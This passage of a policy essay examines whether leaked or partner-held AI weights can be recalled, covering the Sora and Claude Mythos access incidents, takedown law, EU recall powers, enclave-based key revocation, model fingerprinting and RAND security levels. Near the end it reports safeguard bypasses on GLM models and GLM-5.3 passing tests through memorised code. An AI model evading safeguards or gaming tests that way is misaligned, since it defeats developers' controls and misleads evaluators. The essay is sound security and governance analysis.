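OpenAI faced a similar problem with Sora, its video generator, but had not given anyone the weights. *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (Goldman, 2024) reported that on 26 November 2024 artists testing the unreleased tool made their access public to protest what they called exploitative practices. They built a Hugging Face page that used their credentials to let anyone make clips. *Artists briefly leak access to OpenAI’s Sora video generator* (SiliconANGLE, 2024) reported that OpenAI blocked access after about three hours, though Digital Trends said Hugging Face might have done so.

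The clips that visitors had made stayed on social media, but nobody could make more. The closure also affected other testers, since OpenAI apparently cut off everyone with early access, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024).

The three-hour response depended on the artists announcing what they had done. The people who reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 kept quiet. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up. Fortune (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reported on 23 April that they had used the model continuously since its release about 16 days earlier and still had access.

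Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating the report, according to *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026). The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* added that the company had found no evidence of an effect on its core systems. Anthropic does not seem to have said publicly when the access ended.

A developer can therefore revoke hosted access only after it notices the misuse. Revoking access also doesn't remove anything the intruders have already made with the model. If the model is good at hacking, that could include working attacks, although the group reportedly attempted none.

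| Case | What outsiders had | Time until cut-off | Latest sign of availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan, 2022 | Weights | Less than a week | Copy on Hugging Face, October 2025 |
| WizardLM-2, 2024 | Weights | A few hours | Paid hosting, October 2026 |
| VibeVoice 7B, 2025 | Weights | Nine days | Converted copy, August 2026 |
| Sora, 2024 | Hosted access | About three hours | None after the block |
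| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Hosted access, as reported | At least 16 days | End of access not public |

### What the law lets a developer demand

A takedown notice is the quickest legal tool. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects a site that hosts users' files from liability for their copyright infringement only if the site removes material promptly after a valid notice. The uploader can object, and the site then restores the file within 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues. Most hosts comply because they lose little by removing a file. GitHub removed hundreds of repositories at Meta's request in 2023, although no court had considered whether Meta owned a copyright in LLaMA's weights.

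A developer trying to withdraw weights may not hold a copyright in them. American copyright protects works in which a human author has shown at least a little creativity, and a training algorithm sets the weights. Developers can argue that the weights reflect their choices of data and design, or that the weights count as a computer program, which the law defines broadly. Opponents can answer that no person chose any of the numbers. Spending money and effort on training is not enough, because the Supreme Court held in 1991, in a case about a telephone directory, that hard work alone does not create a copyright. European law has a separate right for databases that took substantial investment, but it is unclear whether a model is a database. No court appears to have settled any of this for weights.

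If copyright doesn't cover weights, a licence can be enforced only as a contract, and someone who downloads a leaked copy from a torrent hasn't agreed to that contract.

Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, whether or not it has an author, so it fits partner-only weights well. The developer can sue the leaker and anyone who took the file knowing of the breach. In extraordinary circumstances, an American court can order the seizure of copies without warning the holder, but the developer has to tell the court where the copies are. Protection ends once the secret is generally known, so the law is most useful in the first hours after a leak, when few people have the file and the developer knows who they are.

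Microsoft had already given up most of these legal tools by releasing the two models under open licences. WizardLM-2 came out under the Apache 2.0 licence, which describes its grant of rights as irrevocable, and VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which allows redistribution. LeeAeron's *VibeVoice 7B*, another copy of the larger model, cites that permission and invites any rights holder who disagrees to file a complaint. Microsoft might have argued that the WizardLM-2 researchers had no authority to license a model the safety board hadn't approved, but it does not seem to have tried. A developer whose gated model leaks has a better legal position than one that regrets an open release, because it never gave strangers permission to copy the weights.

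Hosts can also act without a legal claim, as Hugging Face did with GPT-4chan. Gorwa and Veale found in 2023 that model-hosting sites were largely making their own rules, because neither platform laws nor AI laws covered them.

### The European Union's recall power

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission something closer to a recall power. According to the Commission's *Article 93*, it may ask providers of general-purpose AI models to restrict a model's supply on the market, withdraw it or recall it. It can also ask for safeguards where an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. Its AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. The power applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*, and the Commission doesn't appear to have announced using it since.

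A provider that refuses a request to recall a model risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act defines "recall" for AI systems as any measure that aims to get a system back or disable it. If the same meaning applies to models, a provider could comply by making a genuine attempt, even if copies survived.

The power applies to providers, so it has little effect on other people who hold copies of a model. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* quotes the Act's definition of making a model available on the market, which requires a commercial activity. A hobbyist who shares a torrent probably doesn't meet that definition. A company that sells access to a copy in Europe is engaged in a commercial activity, but it isn't obviously the model's provider, and a request to Microsoft would not bind it. The Commission might treat a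 company that had substantially retrained the model as the provider of a new one.

Article 93 works best where developers could already recall a model, either because it is hosted or because their contracts require partners to delete their copies on request. Any developer that shares weights with European partners now has a reason to include a deletion clause, since the Commission could ask it to recall a model and, without the clause, it would have no right to take the copies back.

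### Do companies and casual users stay away?

Defenders of withdrawal can accept all this and still argue that it partly works, because large hosts and businesses will avoid a model its developer has withdrawn, and everyone else will have to look harder for it. Bengio and colleagues similarly judged that takedowns hinder casual bad actors.

Several companies kept offering WizardLM-2 after Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI offered it under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". Featherless' *WizardLM 2 8x22B* (2024) still offered it in May 2026, and in October 2026 OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* (2024) listed it under Microsoft's name at $0.62 per million tokens (word fragments). Download figures also suggest that many users were undeterred. Mistral published its own fine-tuned version of the same base model and never withdrew it. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct-v0.1* reported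 24,702 downloads of that version in a month, and one unofficial copy of WizardLM-2 had about 40% as many. The two figures come from different months of 2026 and probably include automated downloads. WizardLM-2 might also have been the more popular model if Microsoft had left it up.

Withdrawing a model can also draw attention to it. OctoAI reported a surge of interest after Microsoft's deletion, as Reddit users assumed that the missing toxicity test meant the model was toxic and wanted to see it.

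The evidence from GPT-4chan supports the reply better. No commercial host seems to offer the model, though few businesses would want one trained on abuse. A year after the block, in *1 years aniversay since model blocked*, users were still asking each other for the files. One had found the torrent but couldn't get the model to run, and a free online notebook service didn't have enough memory for it. The block didn't cause the memory problem, which comes from the model's size. But these users could have tried the model on Hugging Face without running it themselves, and switching off that demonstration probably did deter people.

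The evidence on VibeVoice is harder to interpret. LeeAeron's copy had 64 downloads in a month. Hugging Face's *VibeVoice*, a duplicate of the community copy, had three downloads. None of the commercial services that work with the site ran it. People may have been using the community copy instead.

Hosts seem to have cared mainly about why the model was withdrawn and whether they might be sued. They had little reason to refuse WizardLM-2, which had an open licence and was withdrawn because its developer had skipped a test. If a model was leaked and its developer objects, companies would probably be more reluctant to use it, as Presser expected with LLaMA. A fraudster probably wouldn't be deterred, since they need only one working copy.

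### Measuring how much use withdrawal prevents

Download counts after a withdrawal show little about its effect without an estimate of what they would have been otherwise. WizardLM-2 was available for only a few hours, too short a time to make that estimate. It may be possible for VibeVoice, because Microsoft removed the larger model after nine days and left the smaller one in place. Hugging Face could compare downloads of the two before and after the removal, counting every copy and conversion of each.

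Suppose the larger model had twice as many downloads as the smaller one while both were available, and half as many after it was withdrawn. The ratio would have fallen from 2 to 0.5, which implies that the withdrawal prevented about 75% of the expected downloads. This estimate would be too high if some people switched to the smaller model, and it would miss files shared by torrent or on other sites. Commercial hosts could provide some of the missing information by reporting how much text or audio customers generated with withdrawn models each month.

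Total use could still fall by three quarters while misuse hardly changed, if the people who gave up were mostly hobbyists. Measuring misuse requires some trace in the output. Microsoft's model card for VibeVoice describes an inaudible watermark in the audio, which the company could look for in recordings that banks and police collect from voice fraud. This count would miss users who had removed the watermark. If the share of fraud recordings with the watermark barely fell after September 2025, compared with the trend for similar speech models that stayed online, the withdrawal prevented little fraud.

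## Whether partner access can be made revocable by technical means

Microsoft could not take back WizardLM-2 because other people already had copies that would run on any suitable computer. A developer could avoid that problem if each partner held only an encrypted file and needed the developer's continuing help to open it. If the developer withdrew its help, the file would be useless. Shevlane described this possibility in 2022, and manufacturers now sell processors that support it.

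### How a partner can run weights it cannot read

Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers are not yet mature enough for large AI models, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), so the partner's machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights inside a protected area of the processor, called an enclave, which even the machine's operating system can't read.

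In outline, the design works like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the partner the encrypted file. It keeps the key on a separate system, the key service.
2. The partner starts a program inside the enclave. The program can load and run a model but contains no secrets, so both sides can read its code beforehand.
3. The processor computes a hash of the program, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software. It puts the hash in a statement, along with a temporary public key from the enclave, and signs the statement. This step is called attestation.
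4. The key service checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects. If they match, it sends the key for the weights, encrypted so that only that enclave can open it.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the enclave and runs the model. The partner sends requests and receives answers.

The signature in the third step is hard to forge because the manufacturer fuses the signing keys into the hardware, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains. Large models also need graphics processors, and Nvidia's H100 was the first to support confidential computing, according to *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), a post from Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory. In the post's set-up, the main processor handles the weights before passing them to the graphics processor, so both chips need an enclave.

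To end a partner's use, the developer tells the key service to refuse that partner. Every later attempt to start the model fails at the fourth step, but an enclave that is already running still has the weights in memory and could continue until somebody restarts it. To prevent this, the developer would have to write the program so that it needs a fresh permit at short intervals and stops without one. With a 24-hour permit, use would end within a day.

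Whether a developer can revoke access also depends on where the key service runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider placing it in the developer's account with the cloud company, on the developer's own machine, or inside the enclave. They read RAND's guidance for the most dangerous models as requiring the last option, because the key then never leaves the enclave. But a developer can't withhold a key that exists only on its partner's machine. The design that best protects against theft may therefore be poorly suited to ending a partner's access, unless the developer adds a permit that it controls.

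If all this works, withholding the key fully recalls the weights, since nobody can use the encrypted file that remains. The partner should still delete that file, because the US National Security Agency has warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

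The method suits partners who only want a model's answers. Researchers who want to study the weights need a readable copy, so an enclave can't replace gated download for them. Partners who want to fine-tune a model fall in between. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says that fine-tuning needs the same protection as running the model.

### Who has to be trusted

Confidential computing reduces how much a developer must trust its partner, but the developer must trust other parties instead. The chip manufacturer has to keep its signing keys secret, because anyone who had them could certify false software as genuine. Whoever builds the enclave program could also add a hidden way to get the weights out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that each party build the program from the same published code and check that the results match.

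The hardest problem is securing the site where the machines run. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that manufacturers design enclaves to resist attacks by other software on the machine. They have generally chosen low running costs over resistance to someone with physical access. Confidential computing in the cloud therefore depends on both the chip company, which supplies the enclave, and the cloud company, which guards the site.

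That division of labour works less well on a customer's own servers, because the customer who guards the site is also the party whose access the developer may want to end. An enclave would probably have prevented the miqu leak, because the employee would have had no readable file to post. It offers much less assurance against a partner organisation that decides to keep the model and is willing to spend money to do so.

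### Products on sale and proposals

In mid-2024 RAND called confidential computing for weights feasible in the near term but not ready for production. Companies have since started to sell it. In April 2025 Google and Nvidia announced that customers would be able to run Google's Gemini models on their own premises. Nvidia said the design would keep customers' prompts private and let model owners guard against unauthorised access. Nvidia reported that by April 2026 Gemini was available in preview on its Blackwell processors through Google Distributed Cloud, Google's on-premises cloud product.

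NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a similar design for other developers. The developer ships an encrypted software package and an encrypted model, and the customer "can run the service, but it cannot read the model". *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, from the software company Red Hat, describes a way to package a model in the standard format for distributing cloud programs so that the model is unusable until it reaches a verified enclave.

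Many customers are paying for privacy, as with Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted. Cohere's *Security Model* says the service is meant to prevent anyone involved in running it, including Cohere, from reading a customer's prompts or the model's responses. The weights pass through the same protected memory, and Intel, which makes some of the processors, runs the service that checks the enclaves (Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*). Demand for privacy is therefore creating a market for the equipment that revocation needs, even if few buyers care about revocation.

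Revoking access by technical means is still a young practice. *AI Security Priorities* ranked confidential computing fourth in importance in July 2026 and described it as something the field should implement. A LessWrong post, *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, gave about 70% odds that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch such systems by mid-2027. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes licences that tie weights to one device and calls the idea novel as far as its authors know. Shevlane had suggested something similar four years earlier, but the claim still implies that no well-known product works this way. There seems to be no public account of a developer ending a partner's access by refusing a key.

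### Marking each recipient's copy

If a partner must have readable weights, the developer can at least mark each copy so that a leak can be traced. Meta could trace the LLaMA leak only through a download link the leaker forgot to remove, and Mistral never explained the watermark in the leaked miqu model.

A model fingerprint is a set of secret prompts to which a model gives unusual answers. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, insert one by fine-tuning the model on these prompts and answers before sharing it. The developer can later test a suspected copy by sending it the prompts, without access to its weights. The prompts read like ordinary questions, so a company running an unauthorised copy can't easily filter them out. To choose each answer, the method ranks next words by probability, skips the most likely ones that together make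 up 80% of the probability, and picks one at random from the next three. Training on an uncommon but sensible answer disturbs the model less than training on a random word would.

Another model might give some of these answers by chance. If the developer tests M prompts and picks each answer from k candidates, the chance that an unrelated model matches more than m of them is at most

exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²).

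With 1,024 prompts and three candidates, an unrelated model should match on at most about 341 of them on average. If a developer required more than 450 matches before accusing anyone, the chance of a false accusation would be about one in ten billion.

The researchers then checked how much of the fingerprint survived fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public set of instructions. With 1,024 prompts, the version of the model that best preserved its general ability still gave 77% of the secret answers, or about 790. A version with slightly lower test scores still gave 97%. With 8,192 prompts, more than 60% survived. All these figures are far above what the developer needs.

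If each recipient's copy has its own fingerprint, recipients who pooled their copies could notice prompts on which the copies disagree. Nasery and colleagues deal with this by placing each secret prompt in each copy at random. In their main test, each of 2,048 prompts had a 24.3% chance of being placed in a given copy, so each copy had about 498. Any two copies shared about 121, few enough to tell them apart, and any three shared about 29, on which they all agreed. With 2,048 copies and groups of three recipients working together, the test almost always identified at least one member of the group.

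The number of prompts needed to guarantee this grows steeply with the size of the group. The formula in their proof gives a number about 20 times larger for three recipients than for two. Nasery and colleagues expect groups to stay small because a service would have to run every member's copy for each request. That assumption is reasonable for a commercial service but weaker for a government.

Because miqu leaked in quantised form, a useful fingerprint also has to survive compression. Published results differ:

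- *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) hides an owner's code in a model with spare digits for correcting errors. After compression to four bits per weight, between 96.9% and 100% of the code's bits were still correct in three models, and fine-tuning left nearly all of them intact.
- *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its fingerprints survived quantisation, and that most models kept them after fine-tuning.
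- *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) found that its own method survived quantisation but that an earlier one, apparently that of Nasery and colleagues, did not.
- *From Construction to Injection* (2025) shows how a mark can partly fail. For one secret prompt, an answer that had produced nearly 40% of detections disappeared after compression to four bits, while another acceptable answer rose to more than 40% and made up for it.

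Fingerprints that allow for some lost answers therefore seem to do better. But each method's developers ran these tests themselves, mostly on models with between 3 and 8 billion weights, far smaller than the models whose leak would matter most. Nasery and colleagues also leave tests of combined alterations, such as pooling copies and then fine-tuning the result, to future work.

A fingerprint can at best identify the partner that received the leaked copy. It doesn't show which employee posted the file, or whether a thief took it from the partner's server. To check the fingerprint, the developer also has to find the leaked model running somewhere that accepts its prompts, which is unlikely if a government took the model for secret use.

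Fingerprinting the weights helps mostly by deterring leaks, which requires recipients to know about the fingerprint beforehand and believe that it works. If each of five partners has an independent 4% chance of leaking, and a well-publicised fingerprint halves it, the chance of at least one leak falls from about 18% to 10%. After a leak, the developer may be able to use the fingerprint to identify whom to sue, but the leaked copies keep working.

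### RAND's five security levels

A partner's promise not to leak weights does little good if the partner can't protect them from theft. The most widely used measure of weight security comes from the report *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which drew on interviews with about thirty security and AI experts. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting known software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins, and defines five security levels by the attackers a system can probably withstand.

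| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Some of the protections RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers making untargeted attempts | Access controls, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, copies monitored |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Software interfaces that make copying harder, approval by several people |
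| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from outside networks, eight independent layers of defence |

RAND's security levels also apply to partners, because the five environments it says developers should protect include sites where another organisation runs the model. RAND warns that thieves can still take the weights if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. A developer at SL4 that gives the weights to a partner at SL2 has therefore protected that model only to SL2. The levels don't cover insiders until SL3, so a customer could have met every SL2 requirement and still had an employee leak miqu. RAND cites LLaMA and miqu as one certain and one arguable example of a leading model that had "irreversibly leaked".

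The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft written with AI companies and government partners, says work has to start now for SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029.

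Later assessments put developers well below that. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (July 2025) stated that no company met SL3. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or below SL3. The rating came from two unnamed sources, according to the Greek news site Newsit (*OpenAI και Anthropic*). But Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the Financial Times on the record that neither was fully at SL3.

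Anthropic conceded in an August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers using advanced techniques, according to Free Press Journal. Anthropic added that no leading developer had reached the required level. OpenAI replied that it has many layers of protection, Newsit reports. The 2025 and 2026 ratings come from different assessors, so they are poor evidence of progress.

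These ratings matter for revocation as well as for theft, which was the concern of Ro Khanna's letters. A developer that keeps the key service on its own systems has to defend them, because an intruder who took control of the service could approve an enclave the developer never authorised. State hackers who can get past SL3 defences might not need to attack the partner.

Developers may be reluctant to pay for higher security levels on their own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one framework, evidently Google DeepMind's, that recommends SL2 for models that greatly assist cyber attacks and SL4 for models that could automate AI research. The framework states that the whole field must adopt SL4 at that point. The evaluation also criticises the framework's promise of measures "generally aligned" with RAND's levels as vague.

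### Where partners hold weights in 2026

Partner-only access now covers several arrangements, which leave the partner with very different things.

| Arrangement | Example | Does the partner have readable weights? | What ends the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented cloud machines | OpenAI on Google Cloud | The host could read them in memory, unless an enclave prevents it | Developer shuts the model down and relies on the host having no copy |
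| Cloud company sells access to another developer's model | Amazon's and Microsoft's AI services | Depends on private contracts | Host's compliance, or refusal of the key |
| Customer's servers, ordinary file | Mistral's early customers | Yes | Customer deletes every copy |
| Customer's servers, enclave | Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud | Not if the enclave holds | Refusal of the key, where there is a connection |
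| Classified government network | o3 at Los Alamos | Not stated publicly | Government's cooperation |

The first row shows that hosted access often also involves a partner. OpenAI runs some of ChatGPT on Google Cloud, according to NVIDIA. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral all give up physical control of the hardware when they serve models from other companies' data centres. Cohere explains that without confidential computing, the company that supplies the machines can read anything in their memory. Cloud companies have strong commercial reasons not to do this, which may be adequate protection, but a developer that says it has shared its weights with nobody may still be relying on its host's good conduct.

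Google Distributed Cloud comes in a connected version and an air-gapped one, which has no link to outside networks (Google Cloud). On an air-gapped machine, the developer can't refuse a key remotely. Expiring permits would still work if staff delivered a new one by hand each month, and the model would stop within a month of the last delivery.

A government might not accept an arrangement that lets a company switch off a model its army or weapons laboratories rely on. OpenAI would presumably need the government's agreement to end the use of o3 at Los Alamos. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes sites with limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, and recommends them for national security work. Proven technology is enough to build them now. They would make theft and leaks less likely, but a government that owned such a site would still decide when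 to stop using the model.

### Testing a revocation

A developer could test the basic mechanism with drills. In each drill, the developer would refuse the key to a partner that was using the model, without warning the operators. It would record when the model gave its last answer, then ask the partner to try restarting the model from backups and on other machines. If 59 drills in a row succeeded, the developer could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 5%. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 1%, it would need about 300 successful drills in a row.

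Drills with a cooperative partner would show only that the mechanism is reliable. To find out whether a partner could keep the model against the developer's will, independent testers would need everything a partner has, including physical possession of a server, and several months to try to extract the weights or keep the model running. RAND's SL4 measures already include attempts to extract the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors use non-public information to verify developers' security claims, and those auditors could also verify a claim that a partner's access is revocable.

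The auditors would also need records of every copy. Key services can log each release of a key, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend doing so to catch illicit use. They also warn that an insecure backup may defeat the whole system. The log would not include copies made before the developer encrypted the weights, so auditors would have to compare it with an inventory of all copies since training, including backups and the versions staff used for testing.

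The results would apply only to the equipment and type of site tested. If the testers extracted the weights from a server in a customer's building, the developer should assume that every customer with the same set-up has a readable copy.

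## How much a leak adds to what the public can already do

If weights leak from a partner, the harm depends on what the leak lets people do that they couldn't have done otherwise. Developers keep publishing open-weight models, so the public can usually download something as good as the leaked model before long, and the leak mainly gives people that capability sooner. LLaMA is the best case for estimating how much time a leak gains people and how they use it.

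### What people built on LLaMA

On 10 March 2023, a week after the torrent appeared, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that runs LLaMA on a computer's ordinary processor instead of a graphics card. By 13 March people had run LLaMA on laptops, a phone and a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card. Llama.cpp now runs most families of open-weight models, and by May 2026 more than 109,000 GitHub users had starred it.

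Stanford University released Alpaca on 13 March. Its makers wanted LLaMA to follow instructions, which base models do badly. They had one of OpenAI's models write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, for less than $500, and fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA on them for less than $100. In a blind comparison with that OpenAI model, Alpaca won 90 times and lost 89. Alpaca's makers were the judges, so the result suggests only that the two models were roughly similar on everyday requests.

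On 30 March a team from several American universities announced Vicuna, a version of the 13-billion-weight LLaMA fine-tuned on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. The team put the training cost at about $300 and claimed that Vicuna reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. The quality figure came from asking GPT-4 to score both models' answers to 80 questions, a test the team called non-scientific.

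Neither university team needed the leak, since Meta's application form was meant for academics like them. They probably worked from approved copies, since both acted as if the licence bound them. The Stanford team asked Meta for guidance before publishing its weights, and the Vicuna team at first published only the differences between its model and LLaMA, which are useless without the original files.

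The leak mattered more to people outside the group of approved researchers. Llama.cpp and Vicuna's file of differences were useful only to people who had LLaMA, and without the torrent only a few thousand researchers would have had it. Within days of Alpaca's announcement, a programmer outside Stanford had repeated the recipe on a single consumer graphics card and published the result. The leak therefore added little to the research findings but greatly increased the number of people who could use them. Some of that increase would have come later anyway. Gerganov had been working on the library behind llama.cpp since September 2022 and had already used it to run OpenAI's speech-recognition model, so he would probably have adapted it to the next good open model.

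### How far the leaks brought access forward

Public substitutes for LLaMA arrived quickly. In April 2023 the company Together AI published a dataset of about 1.2 trillion tokens that imitated LLaMA's training data, based on Meta's description. On 5 May MosaicML released MPT-7B and reported that it matched the LLaMA of the same size. Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July. By this count, the leak gave the public the smallest LLaMA about two months early and the largest about four and a half months early. The real gain may have been larger, since excitement over the leaked models could have led Meta and its rivals to release their models sooner.

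Miqu's advantage lasted less than three months, until Meta published Llama 3, a stronger model of similar size, on 18 April 2024. Stable Diffusion leaked about five days before Stability AI released it, based on the AI Incident Database's date for the leak.

Stable Diffusion also shows that the harm done with a leaked model can be much greater than the harm caused by the leak. Kapoor and colleagues write that pornography made with models derived from it spread quickly across the internet, including images resembling real people who had not consented. Nearly all of this would have happened without the leak, because the developer released the weights publicly within the week.

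### The record of misuse

Little misuse of LLaMA has been documented. The Washington Post reported in June 2023 that hobbyists were using it to build sexually explicit chatbots, which some people would not count as misuse. No fraud, cyberattack or disinformation campaign seems to have been publicly traced to the leaked files. A year after the leak, Kapoor and colleagues described the worries it had caused but cited no incident. They also knew of no evidence that attackers had used any open model to automate the search for software flaws. Criminals were advertising tools for this on the dark web, but it was unclear whether the tools relied on open models.

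These records are poor, so the lack of incidents is only weak evidence that LLaMA did no harm. A fraudulent email doesn't show which model wrote it, and Meta could not see what people did with their copies. Companies that host their models can monitor how they are used. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and CBS News observed that the company could find this partly because Claude runs on a system it oversees. Known misuse will therefore come disproportionately from hosted models. If investigators identified the model in only 1% of cases, there would be a 37% chance that none of 100 crimes involving LLaMA was ever linked to it.

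Records for newer models are not much better. In June 2026 a security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to get round the safeguards of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). That shows interest in misusing the model, but not that an attack took place.

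### Six steps for judging marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues propose a six-step framework for estimating how much risk an open model adds to what already exists. They borrowed the approach from computer security, where analysts begin by listing who might attack and how. The framework can be applied to the senators' example of a message, written by LLaMA, in which someone posing as a son asks for money.

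1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst names the misuse, the people likely to attempt it and their resources. Here a fraudster with little money sends many such messages.
2. **Estimate the existing risk.** Fraudsters were writing these messages by hand long before 2023. They could also have asked ChatGPT for a message from a son who had lost his wallet, without mentioning the fraud.
3. **List the existing defences.** Email services filter out suspicious messages whether a person or a model wrote them, and banks check unusual payments.
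4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** LLaMA made messages cheaper to write and left no company able to close the fraudster's account. Nobody has shown that fraud rose as a result.
5. **Ask how easily defences can adapt.** Filters and banks can change their checks as the messages change, and defenders can use language models too.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The verdict assumes that writing is a small part of the work, compared with reaching victims and collecting the money. It also assumes a model about as good as LLaMA was.

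By this analysis, the added risk of fraud was probably small. But the fourth step needs adjusting for a leak. Kapoor and colleagues compare open models with older technology or with hosted models, while the effect of a leak depends on when the public would otherwise have had an equivalent model.

They reached different conclusions in their two examples. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because defenders have the same tools and better access to their own systems. When they showed a recently discovered flaw to ChatGPT and Llama 2, both spotted it. They judged the added risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. People had made such pictures with image software for years, but an open model fine-tuned on one person's photographs lets people without skill produce them, and its users can easily bypass the safeguards.

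Kapoor and colleagues also applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. Those studies may still be right about the danger, but on their own they don't show that open models add to it.

### Why a permanent release can carry little risk

Kapoor and colleagues call open release irreversible but find little evidence of added risk in several areas. These claims are compatible because a model that can't be recalled may still do little harm. Few people have a reason to use LLaMA in 2026, since they can download far better models for free, so the risk it adds has shrunk without any recall.

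Irreversibility still makes a mistaken estimate of marginal risk more serious. A developer makes that estimate on the day of release, and someone may later find a dangerous use that nobody had thought of. Kapoor and colleagues concede that their framework doesn't cover such surprises. The developer of a leaked model could then only wait for it to become obsolete, which wouldn't repair the harm people had already done with it. That matters most if the harm is permanent, as an epidemic's would be.

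### How far open models trail in 2026

The usual way to measure the lag is to take a new open-weight model, find the closed model with a similar score, and count the months between their releases.

| Who measured it | Published | Type of task | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | About 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
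| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI based its May estimate on an index that combines many tests. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The October 2025 estimate used the same index and was about 7 points. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the later findings, on furniture and hacking.

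AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on 70 short tasks such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher. On simulated break-ins to a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it used fewer simulations. AISI had earlier measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

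The gap may have stopped shrinking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, with earlier closed models and finds a gap at the upper end of AISI's range, though it uses different tests.

Test scores can overstate or understate what open models can do. The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws planted in public code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models also rely on memorised code, so the effect on the measured lag between open and closed models is unclear. Private tests have sometimes shown open models almost twice as far behind as public tests have, possibly because developers train on material close to the public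 tests. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and says it probably underestimated them slightly.

### Models that developers now restrict

When LLaMA leaked, anyone could already use comparable or better models as hosted services. The leak let people run and alter a model privately but gave them few abilities they could not find elsewhere. In 2026, developers withhold some abilities even from paying users of their hosted models, so a leak could give the public abilities it cannot get any other way.

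OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cyber capability. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April for similar reasons. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that both companies require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting security flaws. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for only two weeks, while vetted security partners evaluated it.

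These restrictions would not stop anyone who had the weights. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in their tests.

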